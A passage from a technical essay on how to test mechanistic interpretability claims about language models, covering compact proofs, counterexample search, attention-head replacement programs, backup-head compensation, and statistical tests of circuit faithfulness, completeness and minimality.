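Somani added the prompts already used to the selection set and tried again. The next bracket circuit failed on one of 256 new prompts. In a third round, a quotation-mark circuit failed on one of 512. A bracket circuit got all 512 right, but only by keeping all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it explains little.

### What proof adds

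A proof can cover every input in a stated domain, including rare ones that a random sample would miss. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, showed how an explanation of how a model works can shorten such a proof. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They could check all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, but checking every input becomes impossible as inputs get longer.

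Their explanation was that the head attends much more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. To turn this into a proof, they assumed the worst about everything the explanation left out, counting the network as wrong on any input where the unexplained parts could make it wrong.

They also used the network's structure to check fewer inputs. For the sequence 5, 9, 30, 12, for instance, they didn't need to run the network on that exact mix of numbers. It was enough to show that the network is right on simpler sequences with the same maximum and last number, such as 5, 5, 30, 12 and 9, 9, 30, 12. Using more of the explanation made the proof cheaper but weaker:

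| Method | Approximate operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern of attention to larger numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

Sampling would give a better bound on accuracy. A typical random sample of 3,000 sequences would contain two or three errors, few enough to show with 95% confidence that accuracy is above 99.7%. The proof adds certainty and a measure of how much the explanation accounts for. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of similar length, bounds were tighter for networks that fit the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations on accuracy and simplicity. A weak bound is harder to interpret because it may result from a poor proof technique rather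 than a poor explanation.

The main obstacle to scaling this up is that small unexplained errors accumulate. In a real network they may largely cancel, but a researcher writing a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way unless the researcher can show otherwise. In one case, even in a network with only one layer, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting bound useless.

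Somani tried to prove that a circuit and a program give the same answers by using an SMT solver, software that either finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or proves that none exist. The solver searched for an input in the domain on which the circuit and the program disagree. The first test used a model with about 8,000 parameters and two tasks, matching quotation marks and matching brackets, each with 128 possible inputs. For both tasks, the solver verified that the circuit agreed with the program on every input and that small changes to the circuit's final internal state would not change the answer.

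The larger model, the size of GPT-2, needed major changes first. Somani replaced or removed operations that are hard to encode and substituted programs for the attention patterns of two heads, then adjusted only the weights with which those heads read and write. Together, these changes raised the model's perplexity on web text from 23.0 to 25.6. The final quotation-mark circuit had only three connections and used one of the two programs. Checking it on 1,280 prompts took 67 seconds. With an earlier method, encoding a single prompt took more than eight minutes, so the whole set would have taken about a week.

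The result covers those 1,280 prompts and the choice between a single and a double quotation mark. Somani acknowledges that running the circuit on all the prompts would have been enough to compare the answers. The solver was mainly useful for covering the infinitely many small changes to the internal state. The proof can't be used to estimate a failure rate for other prompts, because Somani used all 1,280 to build the circuit.

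The proof also doesn't show that the original model worked this way. When Somani deleted both original heads, the model still chose the right quotation mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so it had another way to do most of the task. Somani says clearly that the proof applies to the modified model. For now, proof is most useful to researchers willing to build a network they can verify, and much less useful for checking a program against a component of an existing large model.

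### Searching for counterexamples

Short of a proof, a researcher can search deliberately for failures that a random sample would probably miss. In another of Somani's experiments, a program agreed with a quotation-mark circuit on 100% of the examples. Somani trained a small network to imitate the circuit and had the solver compare that network with the program. The solver found that they disagreed on a three-token input, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks. The program chose a double quotation mark to close the quotation, while the original circuit and its imitation both chose a single one.

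A researcher who can write down a rival program can search without a solver, by testing inputs on which the two programs disagree, as Li and colleagues did with badly nested brackets. The rival to P attends to the first token except after an apostrophe. If one token in 1,000 follows an apostrophe, a random sample of 300 positions has a 74% chance of containing no such token, and P would then look perfect even if the rival were right. Testing 300 positions that follow an apostrophe would easily distinguish the two programs.

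A researcher without a specific rival to test can try longer texts, other languages, deeper nesting, or any other kinds of input the program's author didn't look at. They can also vary the inputs that come closest to changing the network's answer, since these need the least change to become failures.

A search that finds no failures doesn't bound the failure rate, because its inputs aren't a random sample. How convincing the result is depends on how thorough the search was, which the researcher can test by planting a known error in the program and seeing whether the search finds it. Failures found by searching shouldn't count toward the estimated overall rate either. The researcher can estimate that rate from a separate random sample, or sample each kind of input separately and weight the results by how common each kind is. For example, if P passes on all 300 sampled positions after an apostrophe,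 the failure rate there is at most about 1%. If such positions make up one in 1,000 tokens, they add at most about one failure per 100,000 tokens to the total. The researcher still needs a large sample of everything else.

If the search finds a failure, the researcher can either narrow the claim to exclude that kind of input or revise the program. A revised program needs to be tested on a new random sample, because the old sample influenced the revision.

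## Replacing the component with the program

However carefully a researcher samples inputs, a good score on H's activity doesn't show that the network would behave the same with P in H's place. The replacement test checks this directly. For each prompt, the researcher:

1. runs the network normally and records its output,
2. runs the program on the input that the component receives,
3. runs the network again with the program's output in place of the component's, and
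4. compares the network's two outputs.

The test weights each error by how strongly it affects later layers. P's output differs from H's by a vector of length 0.50. If each unit of length in that direction changes the logit difference by 3, this error changes it by 1.5.

The result also depends on how much the researcher replaces. They can replace an attention head's whole output, or replace only its attention weights and keep its value vectors. The second option is easier, but it tests only a claim about where the head reads from, because the network still supplies the content that the head copies.

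### Programs for attention heads

Hayes and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind, replacing only attention weights. They studied every head in four models: 144 each in BERT-base and GPT-2 small, 704 in TinyLlama and 672 in Llama-3B. Each program takes a text and returns a full matrix of attention weights. Some programs are very short. In an example from an earlier project page (Hayes, Andreas and Li, *Filtering Attention Heads through Automable Interpretability Experiments*), the first and last tokens attend to the first token, and every other token attends to the next one.

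To write the programs, they recorded each head's attention on simple stories, kept the largest 2.5% of the weights, and gave a summary to Claude Sonnet 4. They scored its program by Jensen–Shannon distance, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence, then showed Claude the best and worst cases and asked for one revision. They kept whichever version did better on held-out stories. Finally, they compared each head with every program written for heads in the same model and chose the one with the highest overlap, which was often a program written for a different head.

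These programs had higher overlap than three baselines in every model. The baselines put each token's attention on a random token, put all tokens' attention on the same random token, or spread it evenly. The baselines did not include P, which would be harder to beat because so many heads attend mainly to the first token. The main text gives an average overlap of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B. But an appendix describes Llama-3B's scores as generally moderate and GPT-2's matches as high-confidence, which is hard to reconcile with these averages, so the exact level of fit is unclear. BERT's heads were harder to match, and a substantial fraction of heads had an overlap below 40%.

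Hayes and colleagues then replaced heads cumulatively, starting with those with the highest overlap. Perplexity rose 16% after they replaced a quarter of the heads, measured on the kind of stories they had used to write the programs. They also tested the models on six sets of multiple-choice questions: HellaSwag (how everyday scenes continue), PIQA (physical common sense), SciQ and ARC-Easy (science), Social IQA (social situations) and COPA (causes and effects). Accuracy did not fall significantly in any of the four models with up to 30–40% of heads replaced, so they conclude that their method can "almost completely capture the functional role" of up to that share of heads.

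Across all pairs of heads and programs, higher overlap went with a smaller rise in perplexity, and the rank correlation was stronger than 0.9 in every model. This is good evidence that overlap separates bad programs from better ones, but it doesn't show that the best programs preserve what their heads do.

### Wrong programs and deleted heads

To test whether the network is sensitive to what replaces its attention heads, a researcher can compare the synthesized programs with a bad attention pattern and with deleting the heads. Hayes and colleagues tried a simple positional pattern. Replacing only 5% of TinyLlama's heads with it raised perplexity by more than 1,000%. The network is therefore sensitive to the inserted patterns, and the synthesized programs are much better replacements than the positional pattern.

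That comparison leaves open whether the programs do better than deletion, because a bad pattern can do more damage than having no head at all. Take the earlier case in which the first token's value vector is zero, those of the name and a comma have length 10, and H's output has length 0.5. If the name's and the comma's vectors are at right angles, three replacements compare as follows:

| Replacement for H | Output | Distance from H's output |
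|---|---|---|
| P: all attention on the first token | zero | 0.5 |
| Wrong program: all attention on the comma | length 10 | 10.0 |
| Deletion | zero | 0.5 |

P is 20 times closer to H than the wrong program is, but replacing H with P has exactly the same effect as deleting H. A head that puts most of its attention on a sink adds little to the network, and replacing it with a wrong program adds a lot of irrelevant content. A program can therefore match the head much better than a wrong program does without reproducing anything useful.

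Starting with the highest overlap makes this more likely, because the heads easiest to describe are replaced first. Hayes and colleagues say many high-scoring programs are not particularly complex. They also note that some models did better on the questions after a few replacements, and suggest this may resemble the effect of pruning (removing) heads.

A comparison with deletion would also give the 16% a scale. A 16% rise in perplexity is a rise in average loss of ln 1.16, or 0.15. If deleting the same heads raised perplexity by 20%, a loss of 0.18, the programs would preserve only about a fifth of what the heads contribute. If deletion tripled perplexity, the programs would preserve 86%. (Both deletion figures are invented.)

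Steady accuracy alone therefore can't support the full claim about 30–40% of heads. The programs may do what the heads did, or the model may hardly need some of those heads for these tasks, in which case the test lacks assay sensitivity. Hayes and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers could remove many heads altogether. The test gives real support to a program only if deleting the head does clearly more damage than replacing it.

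### What 200 questions can show

Accuracy on question sets can also hide moderate losses, since a drop that isn't significant may still be large. Suppose that a researcher uses 200 questions from each of the six sets. For accuracy near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.05

so a 90% interval extends about 8 points either way. Even if the measured accuracy were identical before and after replacement, the data would be consistent with a loss of 8 points on that set. An ordinary test of difference would need a true drop of about 14 points to have an 80% chance of finding it.

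An 8-point loss can wipe out all of a model's accuracy above chance. PIQA and COPA offer two answers per question, so guessing gives 50%. A model that scores 56% could lose its whole ability to answer these questions and drop by only 6 points.

Pooling all six sets would reduce the uncertainty to about 3.4 points. Pairing the results question by question would reduce it further, since both versions of the model answer the same questions. If replacement changes whether the answer is right on 10% of questions, the paired interval extends 3.7 points either way for one set and 1.5 points for all six together. The researcher should also run the same comparison with the heads deleted, to check that the questions require them.

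### Four conditions for programs with several steps

Each of these attention programs describes one component in a single step. A program that describes a whole network has several steps, and Palumbo and colleagues set out four conditions, which they call axioms, for testing it. Component equivalence and component replaceability test each step alone. Prefix equivalence and prefix replaceability test everything from the input up to that step.

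The network and the program use different kinds of values, so the researcher needs two maps at each step. The abstraction map, α, turns the network's activations into the program's values, and the concretization map, γ, turns the program's values back into activations.

Let aᵢ be the network's activations after step i, with a₀ as the input, and let hᵢ be step i of the program. Let pᵢ be the value the program reaches after running its first i steps from the translated input α₀(a₀). Finally, let out(·) be the answer the network gives if it continues from the activations in the brackets. The conditions are:

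| | One step | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | αᵢ(aᵢ) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(aᵢ₋₁)) | αᵢ(aᵢ) = pᵢ |
| Replaceability | out(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(aᵢ₋₁)))) = out(aᵢ) | out(γᵢ(pᵢ)) = out(aᵢ) |

Each equation must hold on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs. The equivalence conditions compare intermediate values. The replaceability conditions are replacement tests that check only whether the network's final answer stays the same.

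Palumbo and colleagues applied the conditions to a small transformer that they had trained on a logic problem called 2-SAT. Each input is a list of ten clauses such as "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or not x₂", with up to five variables. The network has to say whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. It was right on 99.76% of test formulas. Their program has three steps:

1. Parse the text into ten clauses.
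2. Try out assignments. Each of 34 neurons checks whether one or more of the 32 possible assignments satisfy the formula.
3. Answer "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

For the first step, they computed an average activation vector for every possible clause. The abstraction map finds the clause whose vector is most similar to the network's activations, and the concretization map inserts that clause's vector. These are the upper 95% bounds on how often each condition fails:

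| | Step 1: parse | Step 2: try assignments | Step 3: combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 0.4% |
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Component replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The 0.004% is the upper bound that the rule of three gives (3/80,000) for no mismatches in 80,000 test formulas. This counts "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" as the same clause, which is reasonable because they mean the same thing. If the order had to match, the failure rate would be 85%.

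Replacing that same step nevertheless changed the final answer up to 4.2% of the time. The average vector for a clause omits some of the information the network stores at that position, and later layers evidently use a little of the omitted information. A researcher who checked only the intermediate values would have missed this effect.

In the second step, the intermediate values match much less often than the final answers, partly because all 34 neurons have to match at once. If their errors were independent, a failure rate of 18.2% would mean each neuron was wrong only about 0.6% of the time. Errors in single neurons also tend not to change the final answer, because the last step needs only one active neuron and several often recognize the same formula.

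The version of step 2 in the table describes each neuron with a small decision tree, which can include exceptions such as "unless this other assignment also works". A simpler version lists only assignments that activate the neuron. It predicted the neurons worse, with a failure rate of 30.9%, but replacing the neurons with it changed the final answer only 0.3% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the decision trees. Which version is better therefore depends on whether the claim is about the neurons or the final answer.

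Palumbo and colleagues also tested an existing explanation of a network that adds numbers modulo 113. According to that explanation, the network represents both numbers as sines and cosines at five frequencies, combines them with trigonometric identities, and chooses the answer that maximizes a sum of cosines. They report a bound of 0.03%, which again corresponds to no mismatches.

This result is less impressive than it looks, because the intermediate values are continuous and must be made discrete before anyone can check whether they are equal. For the second step, Palumbo and colleagues counted two values as equal if they had the same effect on the rest of the program and of the network. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the equivalence conditions failed on essentially every input. The explanation therefore captures everything about the second step that affects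 the answer, but it doesn't give the values the network computes. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that how they compared values limits what the equivalence conditions can validate.

### How small errors add up

The prefix conditions are necessary because a program can pass at every step and still fail as a whole. The first i + 1 steps give the right value if the first i steps do and step i + 1 is also right. The probability of failure can therefore grow by up to ε with each step, to at most i × ε after i steps. If the errors at different steps are independent, the bound is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁱ. For steps that each fail on 1% of inputs:

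| Number of steps | Worst case | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 50% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 100% | 63.4% |

These are worst-case limits, and later steps can also absorb errors. In the 2-SAT network, prefix equivalence failed on up to 18.2% of formulas after step 2 but on only 1.3% after step 3. Researchers have to measure the total error because they can't calculate it from the errors of the separate steps. For replaceability, there is no general worst-case bound of this kind. Palumbo and colleagues could derive one only by assuming that every step of the network is reversible and that the two maps are exact inverses.

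They demonstrated the problem by damaging their own program. They replaced each clause from step 1 with a random one with 1% probability, which affects about 9.6% of formulas at ten clauses per formula. The results of the component tests for steps 2 and 3 did not change, because those tests start from the network's own activations and never receive the bad clauses. In the prefix tests, the bound for the complete program rose from 1.3% to about 3%.

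Each attention program works from the original text, so a mistake in one doesn't alter the pattern the next one produces. The mistake does alter the content that later heads copy, and it can change the attention of heads the researcher hasn't replaced. Hayes and colleagues included these effects, which adding up the results of separate replacements would leave out, by replacing many heads together.

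### When other components compensate

One objection to all replacement tests is that the rest of the network may make up for a bad program. Palumbo and colleagues describe a network in which two components compute the same thing in parallel. If the program is wrong about both, replacing either one alone can leave the answer unchanged, because the other still does the computation.

This happens in real models. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), the first known example came from GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and three heads called name movers copy that name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that removing all three changes the logit difference between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. A useless program in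 place of the name movers could therefore appear to preserve 89% of the behavior. When Gong and colleagues also removed the backups, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects.

*The Hydra Effect* found similar compensation after ablating whole attention layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single heads on ordinary text. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, but replacing its output with one from another text lowers that logit by only 0.2. The rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3. They found such compensation in several families of models, though it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded what the head had contributed, so the model did better without the head.

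Some of this compensation involves no backup. Before producing its logits, a transformer divides its activations by a measure of their overall size. Removing a head usually reduces that size, which amplifies everything else. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of the compensation to this rescaling, and they found that zero ablation can distort it especially strongly. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation on a different task, so its importance seems to vary.

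Compensation affects deletion as well as replacement, so it doesn't always bias the comparison between them. Suppose that deleting a head would lower the logit difference by 1.00 if nothing compensated, and that a program reproduces 80% of the head's signal:

| | Change after deletion | Change with the program | Share of the deletion effect lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compensation | −1.00 | −0.20 | 20% |
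| Later components offset 60% of any loss | −0.40 | −0.08 | 20% |
| A backup restores 0.90, but only after a complete loss | −0.10 | −0.20 | 200% |

If the compensation is proportional, the program still loses 20% of the effect, but the researcher needs more prompts to measure the smaller changes. If a backup switches on only after a complete loss, a good program looks worse than no program.

Ahmad and colleagues provide evidence for the proportional kind. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then moved those neurons' activations gradually from their normal values to the values for the opposite statement. Of 81 later units, selected because their outputs correspond to words related to truth or falsehood, 68 responded roughly in proportion. Lines fitted to three settings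 predicted the results at two others with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91. Most of these units already opposed the main neurons in the intact model, so weakening the main neurons' signal also weakened the opposition. An apparent backup response may often be this loss of existing opposition.

The pattern held only while activations stayed between the two natural values, and the response leveled off beyond them. Zero ablation can fall anywhere on this scale, and the point can differ from prompt to prompt. A researcher who uses zero ablation as a control should therefore also try a replacement value within the natural range, such as the midpoint between the activations from two contrasting prompts.

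A researcher can also prevent compensation by freezing later components at their original activations, so that they cannot compensate when the component is replaced or deleted. This also blocks the component's legitimate influence on them, so the test measures only the component's direct effect on the output. Alternatively, the researcher can find the backups and remove them from every run, whether it uses the original component, the program or neither. Gong and colleagues find them by measuring how much more each head matters once the main heads are removed. This separated the eight known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that examined only the intact network. With the backups removed, the conclusion applies to the network without them, which is a reasonable setting for studying what the main component does.

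If the claim covers several parallel components, the researcher should replace them together as well as separately. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since 12 heads already have 4,096 subsets. Replacing large groups, as Hayes and colleagues did, catches some of the hidden errors because fewer original components remain to compensate for them. The researcher should still delete the same group as a control.

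### When the replacement works by a different route

A program can also preserve the network's answer without working the way the component does. Some attention programs could use spaCy, a standard language-processing library, to analyze the grammar of a sentence. Successfully replacing a head with such a program supports a claim about which words the head attends to. But the head selects those words by comparing queries and keys, and it may use a much cruder method than grammatical analysis that usually gives the same result.

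Translating the program's output back into activations can also make the network reach its answer by a different route. In the 2-SAT network, Palumbo and colleagues counted a neuron as active if its activation was above 0.5, but when their program predicted an active neuron, they inserted a value of 2. When they inserted 0.5 instead, replacing step 2 changed up to 24.9% of answers for the decision trees and 13.5% for the simpler version, compared with 1.3% and 0.3% at the higher value. A single neuron set to 2 is usually enough to produce the answer "satisfiable", whereas the original network may need several moderately active neurons together. The program is right about which assignments matter, but the near-perfect replacement depends partly on a signal that may be stronger than the network's own.

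In an extreme case, the maps do the computation that the program is supposed to do. Palumbo and colleagues discuss a network that computes 1/x as an intermediate value, where the proposed program has x. If the abstraction map can take reciprocals, the program meets all four conditions. Allowing only linear maps exposes the difference, because a linear map can't convert 1/x to x for more than two values of x.

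How much this matters depends on the claim. An engineer who wants a simpler network can accept any replacement that works on the relevant inputs. Someone who claims that the component follows the program's steps should also report the equivalence results, keep the maps simple, and insert only activations of a size the network normally produces. They can also compare later layers' activations before and after the replacement. If these change a lot but the answer stays the same, the network is probably reaching that answer in a different way.

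## Faithfulness, completeness and minimality of circuits

A replacement test substitutes a program for a component, whereas researchers who study circuits usually leave a chosen set of components running normally and ablate the rest of the network. If the network still does the task, they conclude that the chosen components are the circuit responsible for it.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the best-known study of this kind, identified the name movers in GPT-2 small. It set out to explain how the model completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The paper calls this task indirect object identification, because the right answer is the indirect object. On 100,000 sentences generated from 15 templates, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference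 was 3.56.

A simple procedure solves the task: list the names so far (Mary, John, John), drop any name that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry it out. Most of the work falls to these groups:

- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John", look back to the first, and signal that the name has occurred before. Induction heads, with help from previous-token heads, send a similar signal by another route.
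- S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name movers away from "John".
- Name movers attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The circuit also includes the backup heads and a few negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to.

### How to measure the three criteria

To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each attention head outside it with that head's average output over sentences from the same template that contain three unrelated names. No name repeats in those sentences, so the averages don't indicate which name to drop. Averages over the original sentences would have kept the information that one name occurs twice.

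Let M be the full model and C the circuit. F(·) is the average logit difference when only the heads in the brackets run normally, and C \ K means the circuit without the heads in K. The three criteria are:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. For the 26 heads it is 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87% of the model's logit difference.
- Completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every subset K of the circuit. In other words, the circuit and the model should still behave alike after losing the same heads.
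- Minimality: for every head v in the circuit, there should be some K for which removing v as well makes a large difference, as measured by |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|.

The completeness criterion is meant to detect redundancy. Suppose a network contains two separate circuits, either of which can do the task alone. Each is perfectly faithful. If a researcher has found only one and removes it from both the proposed circuit and the full model, nothing is left of the proposed circuit, but the model still does the task using the other circuit.

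A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads. These gave small gaps. They then searched for the worst case by adding heads to K one at a time, and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit is therefore far from complete by their definition.

Every head passed the minimality test, but some changed the logit difference by only about 1%. Being able to choose K also makes the test fairly easy to pass. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) calls it weaker than its own test, because a head can count as necessary once other heads have been removed.

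Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit without the backup heads or negative name movers. Faithfulness alone would have favored this worse explanation, because its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's. But removing heads at random or in whole groups easily showed that it was less complete. The match may have been close because leaving out heads that push against the right name made up for other losses.

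Later researchers use the same words for different measurements. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines faithfulness as a ratio,

faithfulness = [F(C) − F(∅)] / [F(M) − F(∅)]

where F(∅) is the score with everything ablated. It calls a circuit complete if removing it does as much damage as ablating everything. That is the original condition for a single subset, K = C, so it is much cheaper to test but would miss the gaps that the search found. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures minimality simply as the share of the network's connections that the circuit keeps.

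### Which heads, and what they compute

A claim that a component implements a function specifies both the component and the function. Faithfulness, completeness and minimality all concern which heads matter. Faithfulness supports the claim that the circuit's heads are enough for the task when the other heads output their averages. Completeness supports the claim that nothing outside the circuit also performs the task, and minimality supports the claim that every head in the circuit contributes.

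Faithfulness, completeness and minimality don't test which function a component implements, because the circuit consists of the model's own heads. If Wang and colleagues had swapped the labels "name mover" and "duplicate-token head", every score would have stayed the same. If H belonged to a circuit, a faithfulness test would keep all of H, including the 5% of its attention that P leaves out, so a perfect score would support P no more than any rival program.

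The evidence for what the heads compute came from other experiments. To test whether name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also altered the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads. Changing the encoded position of the first "John" had at least 88% as much effect as changing the S-inhibition heads directly. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% as much. These heads therefore mainly encode where the repeated name is, rather than which name it is.

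Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check the weights to see whether duplicate-token heads detect matching tokens, or work out how induction heads produce the position signal. They also left all of the model's MLP layers, which process each position separately, running normally. When they removed every MLP layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task. So the faithful circuit relies on many components that the explanation doesn't describe.

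One experiment tested the procedure as a whole. If the model drops repeated names, it should struggle when both names repeat. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model prefer the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, it did so 0.4% of the time, so adding a sentence does not by itself cause the errors. This is good evidence that repetition matters, but the results would be the same if the model picked the least-mentioned name.

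### Circuits that miss the model's mistakes

Wang and colleagues' faithfulness metric measures how well the circuit does the task, which is not quite the same as how well it reproduces the model. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) examined the prompts on which GPT-2 small gets the name wrong. Under mean ablation, the 26-head circuit had a faithfulness ratio of 0.956 and gave the model's answer on 99.5% of the prompts that the model gets right, but it reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors. An overall agreement score would barely reflect this, because the model made errors on less than 1% of the 26,000 test prompts.

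They then added 63 combinations of a head and a token position to the circuit. On new prompts, this raised the share of errors reproduced from 14% to 75%, and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same size did less well. Heads outside the published circuit therefore help determine when the model fails, which is often what people most want an explanation to predict. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the more general point that components outside a circuit may handle edge cases even if the circuit captures the main mechanism.

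### The first hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. Two came from transformers whose weights a compiler had written to carry out a known program, so the correct circuit was known in advance. The other four came from trained models. Besides the indirect-object circuit, they were:

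- a greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year;
- a docstring circuit, which predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function;
- an induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence, for example by predicting "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs".

There were five tests. Three are strict:

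- Equivalence: the circuit and the model should outscore each other about equally often.
- Independence: after removing the circuit, the scores of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing a random one that the researchers had added to the circuit.

The other two tests compare the circuit with random ones. The circuit passes the sufficiency test if it reproduces the model's scores better than random circuits do, and it passes the partial necessity test if removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size.

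| Test | Compiled | Induction | Indirect object | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Independence | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Minimality | pass | pass | fail | fail | unclear |
| Sufficiency: size of random circuits it beats, as a share of the model | – | 30% | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Partial necessity | – | pass | pass | pass | fail |

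The docstring circuit's minimality result is unclear because it is listed as a pass in the main text and a failure in an appendix. For the partial necessity test, the table uses random circuits drawn from the whole model. All four trained circuits passed an easier version of this test that used only connections outside the circuit.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the published circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random. The sufficiency results do support the claim that they are far from random, but the comparison is less demanding than it sounds, because even a random circuit with 90% of the model's connections will often lack one that the task needs. The failures on minimality were substantial. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's connections, and a fifth of the indirect-object circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

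With resampling, removing the indirect-object or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the whole model. Shi and colleagues therefore advise against judging a circuit only by how much damage its removal does.

### What the equivalence test can miss

Let w be the probability that the circuit outscores the model on a random prompt. The null hypothesis of the equivalence test is that w lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a circuit passes if the test doesn't reject it. A pass therefore means only that the test found no difference. With 20 prompts, a circuit with w = 0.24 would still pass about 74% of the time.

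Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss a real difference. This omission does not affect the equivalence results for the trained circuits, since all four failed, with w between 0.03 and 0.24. It matters more for the induction circuit's pass on the independence test, which has the same kind of null hypothesis and used only 40 sequences.

More data wouldn't fix the statistic itself, because w ignores the size of each difference. Suppose that the model's logit difference is 3.56 on every prompt, and compare three imaginary circuits on 10,000 prompts. The TOST column uses a margin of 5% of 3.56, or 0.18, for the average change:

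| Circuit's logit difference | w | Equivalence test | TOST | Prompts with the wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 lower on every prompt | 0 | fail | pass | 0% |
| 5 higher on half the prompts, 5 lower on the rest | 0.5 | pass | pass | 50% |
| identical to the model's | 0 | fail | pass | 0% |

The equivalence test gives the wrong result in all three cases. It rejects a circuit with a harmless shortfall, accepts one that picks the wrong name half the time, and rejects a perfect copy because a copy never outscores the original. Shi and colleagues ran into the last problem with the compiled circuits. They could not apply the test to these circuits, but counted them as passing because they perform identically to the model by design.

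Keeping w and swapping the hypotheses would rightly require evidence that the circuit is faithful, but the test would still ignore the size of the errors. TOST on the average change solves the problems with both the tiny shortfall and the ties. With enough prompts, however, it misses large errors that cancel out. (With only 400 prompts, the 90% interval would extend 0.41 to either side, so the second circuit would fail.) The researcher should therefore also set a limit on the share of prompts where the circuit changes the answer.

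By this standard, the published indirect-object circuit does not pass at a 5% margin, because its average loss of 0.46 is 13% of the model's logit difference.

### How much the score depends on the ablation

The figure of 87% for the indirect-object circuit also depends on how Wang and colleagues ablated the other heads. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. It then retested this circuit with different choices:

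- Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score. With ablation at the positions that the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%, even though this version best matches the original hypothesis.
- Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and so did ignoring token positions.
- Calculating the averages from more sentences raised the score.
- Calculating a percentage for each prompt and averaging those gave a higher score than dividing one average by the other.

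The last choice matters because some prompts have a tiny denominator. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, that prompt scores 20,000%. Even apart from such outliers, the middle half of the prompts' scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points. The circuit matches the model on average, but not on many individual prompts.

In their study of the model's errors, Zhang and colleagues found similar variation. The same 26 heads scored 0.956 with mean ablation, 0.906 with replacement values trained to preserve the model's output, and 0.644 with resampling. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* reports that its test could not rank sets of heads when the replacement values were too far from the heads' usual outputs. Confidence bounds, such as those Asiaee calculates for recovery scores on the indirect-object task, account for sampling error but not for the choice of replacement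 values.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

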